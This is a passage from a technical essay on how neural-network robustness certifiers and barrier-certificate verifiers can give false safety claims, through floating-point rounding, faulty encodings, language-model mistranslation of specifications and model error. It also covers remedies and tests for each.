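Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verifiers on shared benchmarks, which can expose errors when tools contradict each other, but a false claim of safety can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample. Szász and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a counterexample in the test network. Verifiers also sometimes wrongly report that a network is unsafe. Cordeiro and colleagues cite counterexamples on some VNN-COMP benchmarks that no longer hold when the network runs in floating point.

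The best-documented errors are in a certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. It uses a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a function can change. In the two-neuron B, for example, the first layer turns x into (x, −x), which stretches distances by a factor of √2. The ReLUs never increase distances, and the output layer can stretch them by √2 again, so B changes by at most 2 per unit change in x. Since B(0) = 1.5, B must be positive wherever |x| is below 0.75. This bound is too weak to cover the whole unsafe set, because the true rate of change is only 1, but it takes almost no computation. A classifier's certifier applies the same method to the difference between two scores, and certifies an image if the difference exceeds the Lipschitz constant times ε.

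The method is safe only if the constant is large enough. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that Leino and co-workers' program could compute a constant that was far too small. The program added 10⁻⁹ to a length before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. When the length was around 10⁻¹⁰, the added amount was about ten times the length, and the error grew as the calculation repeated.

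To show the consequences, Tobler and colleagues took an MNIST classifier that had not been trained to be robust. They rescaled its layers, making the weights in one layer much smaller without changing the function the network computed. At ε = 1.58, the certifier reported 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of these images, so the false claims were not confined to borderline cases.

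Tobler and colleagues found two other faults:

- If all the scores for an image were equal, the program certified the image against changes of any size. Such an image is exactly on the boundary between classes, so the smallest change can alter the result. The program made this mistake because it ignored every class tied for first place instead of only the one it had chosen.
- If the weights were tiny enough, rounding reduced the Lipschitz constant to zero, and the program certified everything.

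They also criticise the program's use of power iteration to calculate its constants. Power iteration approaches the true value from below, so it may give too small a constant even in exact arithmetic. Such an estimate is enough for training but can't support a proof.

### A verified certifier, and the gap that remained

Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for checking that code meets its specification. They proved that the certifier approves an output only if the network would be robust there when run in exact arithmetic. They replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the constant from above, so stopping early is safe, though the certifier may then reject some robust outputs. The program uses exact fractions, so its own calculations have no rounding errors. The proof still assumes a few standard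 mathematical facts and depends on Dafny being correct.

Proving the program correct barely reduced the number of images it could certify. On a robustly trained MNIST network, it certified 95.74% of the test images, against 95.76% for Leino and co-workers' program. But it needed more computing time. Calculating the constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 one. This is done only once per network, and each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The program also handles only a simple class of networks, with ReLU neurons and no constant terms.

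The proof still describes a network that computes in exact arithmetic. The certifier's Lipschitz constants overestimate how fast the scores change, so its certificates might still hold despite rounding in the real network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether they do on the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had used.

On the unaltered networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual values of ε, between 0.141 and 0.3, his search found none for the test images. He then altered the networks by adding very large constants that cancel almost completely in exact arithmetic but cause large rounding errors in single precision. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the certifier's results barely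 changed. On the altered MNIST network, it certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. He found 204 on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 370 on CIFAR-10. These are minimum figures, since his search may have missed some.

The original networks were safe in practice because their rounding errors happened to be small. The certifier never checked the size of those errors, so its proof does not extend to networks from an untrusted source.

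Murray's solution is to calculate how large the errors can be. His method certifies an image only if

margin − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where the margin is the observed difference between the winning score and another score, and L is the Lipschitz constant for that difference. E₁ allows for rounding errors in the observed margin, which may make it look larger than it is. E₂ allows for errors that reduce the margin at some other input within ε. The method derives both limits from the network's weights and the size of the input. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the computer to represent.

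The new check rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted. The next table shows how much the check lowers the percentage of test inputs certified for networks running in single precision. HIGGS contains measurements of particle collisions, and the EMNIST collections contain handwritten letters and digits.

| Test set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding allowed for | Rounding allowed for, with measurements |
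|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured how far the single-precision results differed. These measurements replace some worst-case estimates with smaller limits that are still guaranteed.

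The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its images have more pixels and therefore larger total input values, which produce larger rounding errors, while the permitted change is smaller. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the EMNIST-ByClass network has the same design and loses only slightly more than one percentage point. The new check causes no loss on any of the networks in double precision, but it certifies nothing in half precision, which has only about three decimal digits.

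Neither certifier is a verified program that also accounts for the network's rounding. Tobler and colleagues verified their program but assumed that the network computes without rounding. Murray accounts for rounding and proved his theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but his certifier is an unverified Python program. He used AI tools to develop both the theory and the program, and Rocq checks only the proofs. He audited the Python code and confirmed that its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the results of Tobler and colleagues' program on three networks.

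### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a safety margin, such as verifying a network for changes of 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the margin exceeds the error, and whoever chooses the weights can make the error larger. Murray's results support this objection for altered networks, but also suggest that an informal margin is often enough for networks trained in the usual way. A margin becomes part of a proof once someone has calculated that the error can't exceed it, as with E₁ and E₂.

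Outward rounding protects the verifier's own calculations with relatively little overhead. Accounting for rounding in the running network as well can greatly reduce verified accuracy. Murray compared his method with GPUPoly, which runs DeepPoly on graphics processors and adds an allowance for rounding at each multiplication. Under a setting that deliberately understated single-precision errors, GPUPoly kept 99.6% of its verified accuracy on MNIST, but only 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on EMNIST-Balanced. Murray's method kept at least 76.6% on every image dataset. Both methods allow for rounding, but GPUPoly's allowances grow much faster from layer to layer.

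Another approach is to fix the execution order. Szász and colleagues show that if the program always performs the same operations in the same order and precision, bound propagation that follows exactly those steps is practically sound. But engineers then have to give up many of the optimisations that make networks fast, and a new library version or processor may require a new proof. This may be acceptable for a small controller on a single processor core, but less so for a large vision network. The error limit that Murray uses for sums of products avoids the restriction because it covers every order, although it doesn't cover faster algorithms that rearrange the calculation, such as Winograd's.

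Another option is to avoid floating point. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order unless they overflow, so a network that uses them can match its verifier exactly. Such networks need different verification methods, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied them much less. Using exact fractions only in the verifier would not be enough, because the result would apply only to a network that also ran on exact fractions.

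Another approach is to translate the network into ordinary program code and verify that code, including how it rounds numbers. Murray reports that tools for this are still limited to small networks. The largest network in one 2025 benchmark had 170,000 parameters, and the tools solved few of its problems.

A barrier certificate for a neural controller often has enough margin to tolerate rounding errors. In the four-dimensional system that we checked by hand, everywhere on the boundary, B falls at a rate of at least 15 and its gradient has length 10. If a controller produced part of that motion, and rounding changed the velocity by at most 0.001, the Lie derivative would change by at most 0.01, which is far too little to invalidate the proof. But someone has to establish the limit of 0.001 from the controller's actual weights, because a generator could propose a network whose rounding errors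 are far larger than its ordinary behaviour suggests, like Murray's altered networks.

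## How can a correct proof about the wrong formula produce a false safety claim?

A solver proves facts about the formula in its input file. If that formula describes a different system or encodes a different property from the one in the safety claim, the proof can be correct while the machine is unsafe. A better solver doesn't help, because the original solver's answer about the formula is already correct.

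An encoding error is dangerous when it removes counterexamples from the query. An encoding that only adds states or motions can cause false alarms but not a false safety claim. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example in which a network's yes-or-no input is encoded as any number between 0 and 1. The verifier may then reject a good network because of a meaningless input such as 0.97. But it still checks 0 and 1, so an acceptance holds for both valid inputs.

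### A sine replaced by a polynomial

Let x′ = sin x, with the initial set [2.5, 2.6] and the unsafe set [2.9, 3.0]. Z3 can't process sine, so suppose someone replaces sin x with x − x³/6, the first two terms of its Taylor series. The candidate certificate is B(x) = x − 2.75.

B is at most −0.15 on the initial set and at least 0.15 on the unsafe set, so the first two obligations hold. B is zero only at x = 2.75. Its gradient is 1, so its Lie derivative there equals the velocity, which in the encoded system is 2.75 − 2.75³/6, or about −0.72. Because this is negative, the solver finds no violation and the certificate passes.

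As a statement about x′ = x − x³/6, this is right. That system has an equilibrium at √6, about 2.45, and every initial state sinks towards it. The real system does the opposite. The sine of 2.75 is about +0.38, so the state is moving up towards the unsafe set when it crosses B = 0. The time it takes to get from a to b is

ln tan(b/2) − ln tan(a/2),

which is about 0.83 time units from 2.6 to 2.9. From 2.5 it takes about 1.01, so every initial state reaches the unsafe set.

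The polynomial is an excellent approximation near zero. At x = 0.5 its error is below 0.0003, but at x = 2.75 it is about 1.10. Taylor's theorem limits the error to |x|⁵/120, and a sound encoding includes that limit:

x′ = x − x³/6 + r, where |r| ≤ |x|⁵/120.

The solver may choose any permitted r. At x = 2.75, r can be as large as 1.31, so the Lie derivative can be anywhere between −2.03 and 0.59. The solver can pick r = 1, for example, which makes the derivative 0.28, so it returns sat and the checker no longer accepts the certificate. The query still contains only polynomials, so Z3 can handle it.

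A wide remainder also causes false alarms. For the reversed system x′ = −sin x, the same B is a valid certificate, but the encoding with the remainder allows derivatives from −0.59 to 2.03, so the verifier rejects it. Adding the next term of the series, x⁵/120, lowers the error bound to |x|⁷/5040. The sine of 2.75 must then lie between 0.35 and 0.84, so the verifier can reject B for the original system and accept it for the reversed one. A straight line also works if it is close to the sine curve at x = 2.75. The tangent at x = 3, for example, is off by at most (x − 3)²/2, which is about 0.03 at x = 2.75.

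### Queries that no state can satisfy

Suppose an engineer means −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 but types x ≥ 2 and x ≤ −2. No number satisfies both, so every query that includes this range is unsat, and every candidate certificate passes, whatever the system. This is called vacuous verification. The engineer can detect the error by checking the premises alone, before adding the violated condition, which should return sat.

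The sets X, X_I and X_U each need this test, because one empty set is enough to produce a false safety claim. If only the unsafe set is empty, the constant function B(x) = −1 certifies any system. It is negative on the initial set, as the first condition requires. The second condition holds because there are no unsafe states, and the third holds because it applies only where B is zero, and B is never zero.

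Premises can also be contradictory for some states and satisfiable for others. The mixed-integer encoding of a ReLU in the previous section assumed that the neuron's input z lies between −1 and 1, and one of its inequalities limits the output h to 1. If someone reuses that encoding for the network B(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) on a larger unsafe set, from −3 to 3, the constraints at x = 3 require both h ≥ 3 and h ≤ 1. No h satisfies both, and the same conflict excludes every state with |x| above 1 from the query. The optimiser therefore reports a minimum of 0.5, although B(3) is −1.5. The simple test misses this mistake because the premises as a whole are satisfiable. A better test is to substitute particular states, such as the corners of the unsafe set, and check whether the constraints still have a solution.

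Forgetting to negate a condition can also make a query impossible to satisfy. The solver searches for violations, so each condition has to be negated first. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that VNN-LIB, the standard language for giving properties to neural network verifiers, leaves this to the user. Suppose the condition is that B > 0 on every unsafe state. The query should ask for an unsafe state where B ≤ 0, but a user who forgets the negation asks for one where B > 0. A good candidate then produces sat and is rejected, while B(x) = −1 produces unsat and passes. Users would probably notice the mistake because good candidates would keep failing.

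A negation is harder to notice as wrong when each condition has been negated but "and" has not been changed to "or". Peruffo and colleagues' query joins the three possible violations with "or". With "and", it would ask for a state in both the initial set and the unsafe set. These sets don't overlap, so the query would always be unsat. The negation of −1 ≤ u ≤ 1 is "u < −1 or u > 1", and if "and" replaces "or", no u satisfies it. Submitting B(x) = −1 and B(x) = 1 would reveal either mistake, because the first must fail on the unsafe set and the second on the initial set. Checking that the sets are non-empty would not.

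### Signs, quantifiers and units

Papers use different sign conventions for B. Taheri and colleagues make it negative on the safe side, while Cao and colleagues make it positive there and require it to increase on the boundary. Either convention works, and if the generator uses one while the checker uses the other throughout, the checker rejects good candidates but doesn't produce a false safety claim. A false claim can arise when the checker itself mixes the two. Suppose its first two conditions follow Taheri and colleagues and its third follows Cao and colleagues. For the cart that rolls into the wall with x′ = 1, B(x) = x is negative at the start, positive at the wall and increasing at x = 0, so B passes. This cart is a good test for any checker because it is certain to crash and therefore has no valid certificate.

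Quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists") matter when the system has more than one kind of input. Suppose x′ = −1 + d, where the wind d can take any value from −2 to 2. A certificate has to hold for every wind, so the solver should look for a state and a wind that together break the condition. With B(x) = x, it finds x = 0 and d = 2, where the cart moves towards the wall at speed 1.

Now suppose that someone copies the encoding used for steering. Steering requires only that some input keeps the state inside, so a violation is a state where every input fails. With this encoding applied to the wind, the checker searches for a state on the boundary where the cart moves outward whatever d is. No such state exists, because a headwind stops the cart, so the certificate passes. It would also pass if someone fixed d at 0 for simplicity. Checking the same candidate against a constant wind of d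 = 2 exposes either mistake. A certificate valid for every wind must be valid for this one, but the checker will reject the candidate.

Komendantskaya's example of one car following another shows how mixing units can produce a wrong formula. The safety condition is that the gap between the cars exceeds v²/(2b), where v is the speed at which they approach each other and b is the braking rate. At 20 metres per second with a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres. The same braking rate is 18 kilometres per hour per second. If someone enters 18 for b but leaves v in metres per second, the formula gives 11 metres. A car that starts braking 12 metres away would then count as safe, although it would hit the other at almost 17 metres per second. An engineer can catch this error by testing the formula on a few states already known to be safe or unsafe.

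A mistake in units can also make a query vacuous. Komendantskaya's network takes inputs scaled to between −1 and 1. If the property given to the verifier includes the condition v ≥ 20, in metres per second, no permitted input satisfies it, so the verifier approves any network.

### A published result with missing states

Published work contains errors of this kind. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) compares its verifier with one that Wu and co-workers published in 2023. Both certify regions of attraction, which are sets of starting states from which the system settles at its equilibrium. For a six-dimensional model of an aircraft that takes off vertically, Yang and colleagues found that the earlier program had missed part of the region it was meant to check, because its code took a minimum where the definition called for the max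 norm, the largest absolute value among the coordinates.

Such a slip can leave much of the region unchecked. Verifiers of stability often leave out a small box around the equilibrium. Suppose the region has six coordinates, each running from −1 to 1, and the verifier should check every state whose largest coordinate is at least 0.1 in size. This leaves out only a millionth of the region. If the code uses the smallest coordinate instead, it skips every state with even one coordinate below 0.1 in size, which is about 47% of the region. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from the aircraft model.) A test of ten random states from the intended region would almost certainly include one that the code skips. With a smaller box, the skipped strips would be thinner, so the test would need more states.

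Yang and colleagues report that the corrected program failed on the aircraft, so the original success seems to have depended on the missing states. The failure means only that nobody had proved the aircraft would stay under control, not that it would have lost control. To compare running times fairly, they used the same incomplete region for their own verifier, which took 217 seconds against 1,935. Those times don't measure how long it takes to certify the aircraft over the full region.

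They also mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems in an influential 2019 method by Chang, Roohi and Gao, but give no details. They also criticise how several earlier groups chose their regions of attraction, which did not guarantee that the state stays inside them. This is a fault in the proof rule, so correct code would not have fixed it.

### Copied controllers and skipped moments

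Even if the safety conditions are right, the formula may describe a slightly different controller from the one in the machine, because the weights can be rounded when someone copies them into the solver's input. This rounding happens once, separately from the rounding discussed in the previous section, which occurs while the network runs.

Let x′ = 0.8x + u, where the controller computes u = −(w₁ + … + w₁₀₀)x. Each of the 100 weights is 0.0051, so the machine applies u = −0.51x. If the encoding rounds to two decimal places, each weight becomes 0.01 and the encoded controller is u = −x. With B(x) = x² − 1, the Lie derivative on the boundary is −0.4 for the encoded system and +0.58 for the real one. Rounding changed each weight by less than 0.005, but the errors all had the same sign, so they added up to 0.49.

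Comparing the outputs of the deployed and encoded controllers on the same states can reveal this mismatch. At x = 1, they return −0.51 and −1, respectively. The mismatch is also easy to avoid, because every floating-point number can be written exactly as a fraction, which an exact solver can accept. For example, the single-precision number closest to 0.1 is 13421773/2²⁷.

In more complicated networks, it can be unclear what each layer computes. Cordeiro and colleagues report that people still convert networks to the ONNX format largely by hand, without verifying the result. ONNX also has no formal semantics. Its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image networks, in a single sentence with no formula, and for some operations it points to other software libraries. Two tools could therefore interpret the same file differently without either breaking the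 standard.

A discrete-time encoding of a continuous system can miss what happens between steps. Suppose a cart moves at 10 metres per second and the model records its position every tenth of a second, so x[k+1] = x[k] + 1. It starts in [0, 0.2], and the unsafe set is a narrow crossing, [2.4, 2.6]. The function

B(x) = −cos(2π(x − 0.1))

looks odd, but it meets all three discrete-time conditions. It is at most −0.8 on the initial set and at least 0.3 on the crossing, and it never changes from one step to the next because it repeats every metre. The certificate is correct about the recorded positions. The real cart drives through the crossing between two of them.

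Comparing the distance travelled in one step, 1 metre, with the width of the unsafe set, 0.2 metres, reveals the danger. One remedy is to enlarge the unsafe set by half a step, 0.5 metres, on each side, because every point on the cart's path is within that distance of a recorded position. The cart can no longer jump over the enlarged set, [1.9, 3.1], and no valid certificate exists. The same method works for curved paths if a maximum speed can be established. It may be too cautious for fast systems with long steps, because the enlarged set can include states that the system needs.

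### Who writes the encoding?

The encoding is part of the trusted base, so it matters which parts of it a language model can influence.

In Taheri and colleagues' framework, a verifier agent chooses a solver, applies "symbolic conversions or Taylor approximations when necessary", and changes solvers or time limits after a failure. Taheri and colleagues print the prompts used to have a language model choose a solver from the dynamics and B, decide whether to retry with more time after a timeout, and choose a different solver after an error. None of these prompts mentions an approximation, and the description of the agent doesn't give the degree of the Taylor polynomials, the range on which they apply or a bound on their error. A reader therefore can't tell whether an accepted certificate for a system with sines or exponentials covers the original system or only a polynomial approximation of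 it.

The certificates may still be valid. For the pendulum-like system described earlier, B is the squared distance from the origin minus 4, so x₁ lies between −2 and 2 on the boundary. There the cubic approximation of sin(x₁) is off by at most 0.27. The controller cancels most of the sine, so sin(x₁) appears in the Lie derivative only in the term −0.3·x₂·sin(x₁), and the approximation changes the derivative by at most 0.16. The derivative is below −21 everywhere on the boundary, so the certificate is valid with or without the approximation.

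Other systems may leave less room for approximation error. In discrete time the third condition applies to all of X, and if X is the whole space, the error of a Taylor polynomial has no upper limit. A solver is also most likely to need an approximation in these cases, since Z3 and Yices can't process sine or cosine.

Cao and colleagues give the language model a smaller role. A person supplies a specification that lists the dynamics, the sets, the permitted control inputs and the property to prove. The model proposes only B and a controller. A program then generates one obligation for each premise of the theorem for that property, builds the negated queries and sends them to the solvers. If a solver can't handle an obligation, the program passes it unchanged to a proof assistant.

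This also prevents people from forgetting a condition. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, each control input has to stay between −1 and 1. One of the four obligations the program generates is that the proposed controller never exceeds these limits. Someone working from the usual three conditions could easily leave it out, and the certificate might then rely on forces that the motors can't produce. In BarrierBench, the prompts for controlled systems include the advice to "ensure controller bounds are reasonable", which a solver can't check.

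A mistake in the generating program would affect every system, but one careful audit of that program would cover them all. The specifications remain a weak point. Cao and colleagues collected 233 candidate entries from 15 papers and BarrierBench, then reduced them to 80 distinct systems. A person or program had to copy each system's equations and sets from a publication, and no solver can confirm that the copy is right.

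Specifications for neural networks can also be hard to read. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, a robustness property that fits on one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines in the VNN-LIB format, which few people would proofread. They describe two languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which the user writes a compact property with explicit quantifiers and a compiler generates the long version. In Vehicle, the user can also state how the system scales a network's inputs and outputs, and the compiler handles the conversion. This approach requires trusting the compiler, but a person can at least read its input.

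### How often do language models mistranslate?

An engineer might also have a language model write the specification from a description in English. Researchers have tested this kind of translation mostly on mathematics problems, where the model turns an informal statement into a formal one in a language such as Lean. Lean checks that the result is well formed, but it can't check that it means the same as the original.

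In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 university-level statements into Lean. The most elaborate system, an agent that could use Lean and other tools, produced a translation that Lean accepted for 87.2% of the statements. An automatic judge rated the translation faithful for 57.7% of the statements. Because the judge sometimes rejects good translations, people reviewed every rejection, and they confirmed real errors for 23.8% of the statements. More than a quarter of the translations that Lean accepted were therefore wrong. Across all eight systems, the share of translations that Lean accepted exceeded the share judged faithful by 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

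Lean's error messages produced most of the agent's improvement in getting statements to compile, but nearly half of that improvement came from statements that failed the test for meaning. A model that sees only compiler errors gets feedback on whether its statement is well formed, and it can fix an error by changing what the statement means.

Models make mistakes like those in this section when they write formal statements. In *StepFun-Formalizer* (2025), two Lean experts reviewed 100 statements written by models. Common faults included misreading the problem, choosing the wrong formal object for a mathematical term, and stating only one direction of an "if and only if". *FormalRx* (2026) sorts errors of meaning and form into 28 categories.

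Models can also leave properties out of the specifications they write. *VeriBench* tests coding agents on writing programs in Lean, stating theorems about them and proving those theorems. A language model judge estimated that each of the three agents' theorems covered at most 11% of what the reference theorems state. The judge's scores correlated only moderately with those of five human raters (r = 0.70), so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, an agent can prove every theorem it states even if those theorems cover very little, much as a certificate can pass a check against an empty unsafe set.

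People make such mistakes too. *ReForm* (2025) describes an expert-written entry in ProofNet, a collection of formalised mathematics, in which √11 had become 11 and "degree ≤ 80" had become "degree < 80". *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports errors in 42.5% of the examples checked in FOLIO and 42% of those checked in MALLS, two partly human-curated collections that pair English sentences with logical formulas. Researchers use collections like these to score language models, so some published scores depend on faulty reference answers.

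None of these rates applies directly to safety certificates. A barrier certificate's specification consists of a few equations and some simple sets. It is much more regular than a university mathematics problem, so a model may well make fewer mistakes with it. But given these rates, a well-formed specification can't be assumed to be correct.

### What the tests can and cannot find

Each test described so far catches particular mistakes. Checking that the premises are satisfiable catches contradictory premises, but it can't catch a range that is satisfiable and wrong, such as 2 ≤ x ≤ 20 in place of −2 ≤ x ≤ 2.

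Testing the checker on a known unsafe system, like the cart, catches errors in the shared machinery, such as reversed signs or a missing negation. It misses errors in the description of the real system, because the cart has its own equation. To catch those, engineers can simulate the real system's original equations from an allowed starting state and add a state that the trajectory visits to the unsafe set. No valid certificate then exists, so the checker should reject every candidate. In the sine example, a trajectory from 2.6 reaches about 2.81 after half a time unit. If we declare 2.81 unsafe, the checker still accepts B = x − 2.75 under the polynomial encoding, which proves that the encoding is wrong.

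Another test is to put a deliberate error in the encoding and see whether the verdict changes. In the four-dimensional system that we checked by hand, x₃′ = −0.5·x₃. If we change the sign, the Lie derivative at the boundary state (4.5, 1.5, 5, 0) becomes +25, so the checker should reject the certificate. If it still accepts, that equation probably never reached the solver. But some changes, such as replacing −0.5 with −0.4, leave the certificate valid, so a person has to work out which unchanged verdicts are suspicious. The test also shows only whether the solver uses a line of the encoding, so it can miss a wrong coefficient in a line that the solver does use.

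A second encoding, written independently from the same description, can reveal a wrong coefficient. Comparing the verifier's verdicts on the two encodings is a weak test, because the same certificate may pass under two different formulas. A stronger test is to use a solver to search for a state where the encodings disagree. If one uses the polynomial and the other uses the sine, dReal can search between 2.5 and 3 for an x where they differ by more than 0.01, and every x in that range qualifies. The search won't reveal an error if both encodings rest on the same misreading of the description, or if the description itself is wrong.

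*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes an automated version for language models. A model translates a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and turns that English into a second formula. An SMT solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. In a separate comparison of the English texts, rules that failed this check had drifted in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed. The check is therefore informative, but a rule can pass even when its first formula is wrong. If the model turns "at most 80" into "less than 80" and then describes the formula accurately, the second formula will match the first. *FormalRx* also warns that translating a formula back into English can hide the original error, because the new text may sound consistent with the source when the formula isn't.

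Simulation avoids the formulas, as long as the simulator uses the original equations and not a copy of the encoding. In the sine example, a single run from any initial state would reveal the collision, because every initial state is dangerous. If only a few initial states are dangerous, the simulation has to start from one of them to reveal a collision.

If a share p of the states violates a condition, n independent random samples all miss the violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 5,000 and p = 0.06%, this is about 5%. So if 5,000 samples contain no violation, we can say with 95% confidence that violations make up less than about 0.06% of the states, weighted by how often the sampler picks them.

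The quick test by Taheri and colleagues uses 5,000 samples. It draws 1,500 from the initial set and 1,500 from the unsafe set, which bounds the violation rate in each set at about 0.2%. The other 2,000 come from the whole state space and give a bound of about 0.15%. In continuous time, these 2,000 samples provide little evidence about the third condition, which applies only where B = 0.

When a state space has many dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and take up very little of the space's volume. In eight dimensions, the most that BarrierBench includes, a box a quarter as wide as the state space in every direction takes up about 0.0015% of the space's volume. If every state in that box violated a condition, 5,000 random samples from the whole space would miss the box about 93% of the time.

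## Does the guarantee survive a model that differs from the real system?

The tests in the previous section compare an encoding with the model's equations, not with the machine. Suppose someone measured two constants badly in the four-dimensional system we checked by hand. The model contains x₁′ = −x₁ + 4.5 and x₂′ = x₁ − x₂ − 3, but the machine follows x₁′ = −x₁ + 9.1 and x₂′ = x₁ − x₂. The encoding copies the model exactly, the solver correctly accepts the certificate, and every simulation of the model settles at a safe equilibrium. The machine, started at (2, 0, 0, 0), moves toward (9.1, 9.1, 0, 0) and enters the unsafe set after about 6.3 time units.

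No solver can detect that the equations are wrong, because they are its only information about the machine. Measurements can reveal the error, but they are never exact, so some difference between the model and the machine always remains. The certificate applies to the machine only if that difference is small enough.

### How much error a certificate can absorb

Write the real motion as x′ = f(x) + e, where f is the model and e is the model error, a velocity that may vary with the state and over time. Suppose e is never longer than ε. The real rate of change of B is then

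∇B(x)·f(x) + ∇B(x)·e.

The second term is largest when e points in the same direction as the gradient, and it can't exceed ε times the gradient's length. B therefore falls on its boundary, whatever the error does, if

∇B(x)·f(x) + ε‖∇B(x)‖ < 0 for every x in X with B(x) = 0.

This is the robust barrier condition. With it, the earlier proof about the last moment at which B was zero still holds. If the error can jump, as a gust of wind can, the limit ε also has to hold in a thin layer around the boundary. A solver can check the condition by treating e as another unknown, like the wind in the previous section.

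In the four-dimensional system, the Lie derivative is at most −15 on the boundary and the gradient has length 10 there. If the model error has length at most ε, the condition becomes −15 + 10ε < 0, so the certificate still holds for any error of length less than 1.5.

A slightly larger error can invalidate the certificate without making the machine unsafe. At the boundary state (4.5, 1.5, 0, 5), the model gives x₄′ = −1.5. A constant push of 1.6 on x₄ would make x₄ rise there, and the machine would settle at x₄ ≈ 5.33, outside the ball. But the push doesn't affect x₁ or x₂, so the machine stays away from the unsafe set.

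Replacing the 25 in B with another valid constant changes the tolerance. For a ball of radius r, the Lie derivative is at most −0.6r² and the gradient has length 2r, so the certificate tolerates errors shorter than 0.3r. Across the range of valid constants given earlier, the tolerance runs from about 0.96 to just under 2.62, so certificates with larger balls still hold for the machine under larger model errors. The two badly measured constants produce an error of (4.6, 3, 0, 0), whose length of about 5.5 is too large for any of these certificates.

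### Where ε comes from

ε has to cover two kinds of uncertainty that Abate distinguishes in a model. The first is a lack of knowledge, such as an imprecisely known parameter, which further measurements can reduce. The second comes from disturbances that remain however much data engineers collect.

Suppose engineers know the constant 4.5 to within 0.2, and the rate 0.3 in x₄′ = −0.3·x₄ to within 0.05. On the boundary of the radius-5 ball, x₄ is at most 5 in size, so the error in the rate changes the velocity by at most 0.25. The two errors affect different coordinates, so their combined length is at most √(0.2² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.32. That leaves about 1.18 of the tolerance for wind, friction and anything else the equations leave out.

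The solver takes ε as given and can't confirm it. Future errors may exceed the largest one measured, and the measurements may come from the wrong states. In this example B never rises under the model, so a machine that follows the model stays within about 3.2 of the centre, but the robust condition needs ε to be right at a distance of 5. Records of normal operation would therefore contain no data from the states that matter, and engineers would have to drive the machine there deliberately or extrapolate from physics. A smaller ball lies closer to the data but tolerates less error.

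Conditions can also change after the measurements. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, note that payloads and wind can alter an aircraft's dynamics enough to compromise its safety. Their safety controller learns the disturbance during flight and acts more cautiously while its estimate is uncertain. It measures that uncertainty with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a bound the next error is unlikely to exceed. In the simplest version, if 99 past errors and the next one are equally likely to have occurred in any order, the next one has at most a 1% chance of exceeding all the others. The resulting safety guarantee is also probabilistic, and it assumes that the model and the trajectory are suitably smooth.

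### Training for a larger margin

Engineers can also train the certificate to tolerate more error. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) does this for discrete-time systems that must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. The certificate is a function V that is at most 1 on the initial set and at least 1.2 on the unsafe set. Until the system reaches the goal, V must fall by at least a margin m at every step.

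In discrete time, the robust condition requires V to fall for every next state within a given distance of the predicted one. Suppose V falls by at least m at the predicted next state and has Lipschitz constant L. Moving the next state by a distance d changes V by at most Ld, so V still falls if d is less than m/L. Training can raise this limit by making V flatter.

The Lipschitz argument doesn't hold everywhere for the networks of Wang and colleagues, because they overwrite the network's output with 1.2 on unsafe states and −10 on goal states. V therefore jumps at the edges of those sets and has no Lipschitz constant there, so a small push across the edge of the unsafe set could raise V by more than Ld. The figures below don't depend on this argument, because Wang and colleagues got them by checking the robust conditions directly with Marabou, a neural network verifier.

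The experiments compared standard training with three robust methods on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two dimensions. The table gives the largest error per coordinate that the verifier could certify, first in the main experiment and then as an average over five repeats.

| Training method | Pendulum, main | Pendulum, average | Docking, main | Docking, average |
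|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 0.0094 | 0.0086 |
| Limit on V's Lipschitz constant | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 |
| Larger required fall in V | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 0.0156 | 0.0154 |
| Training on worst-case errors | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0131 | 0.0124 |

Wang and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 4.6 times", based on the rise from 0.0015 to 0.0084 on the pendulum. The 0.0015 baseline seems to have come from an unlucky run. Over the five repeats, the same method certified about 1.7 times as much error as standard training on the pendulum, and 1.9 times as much on docking.

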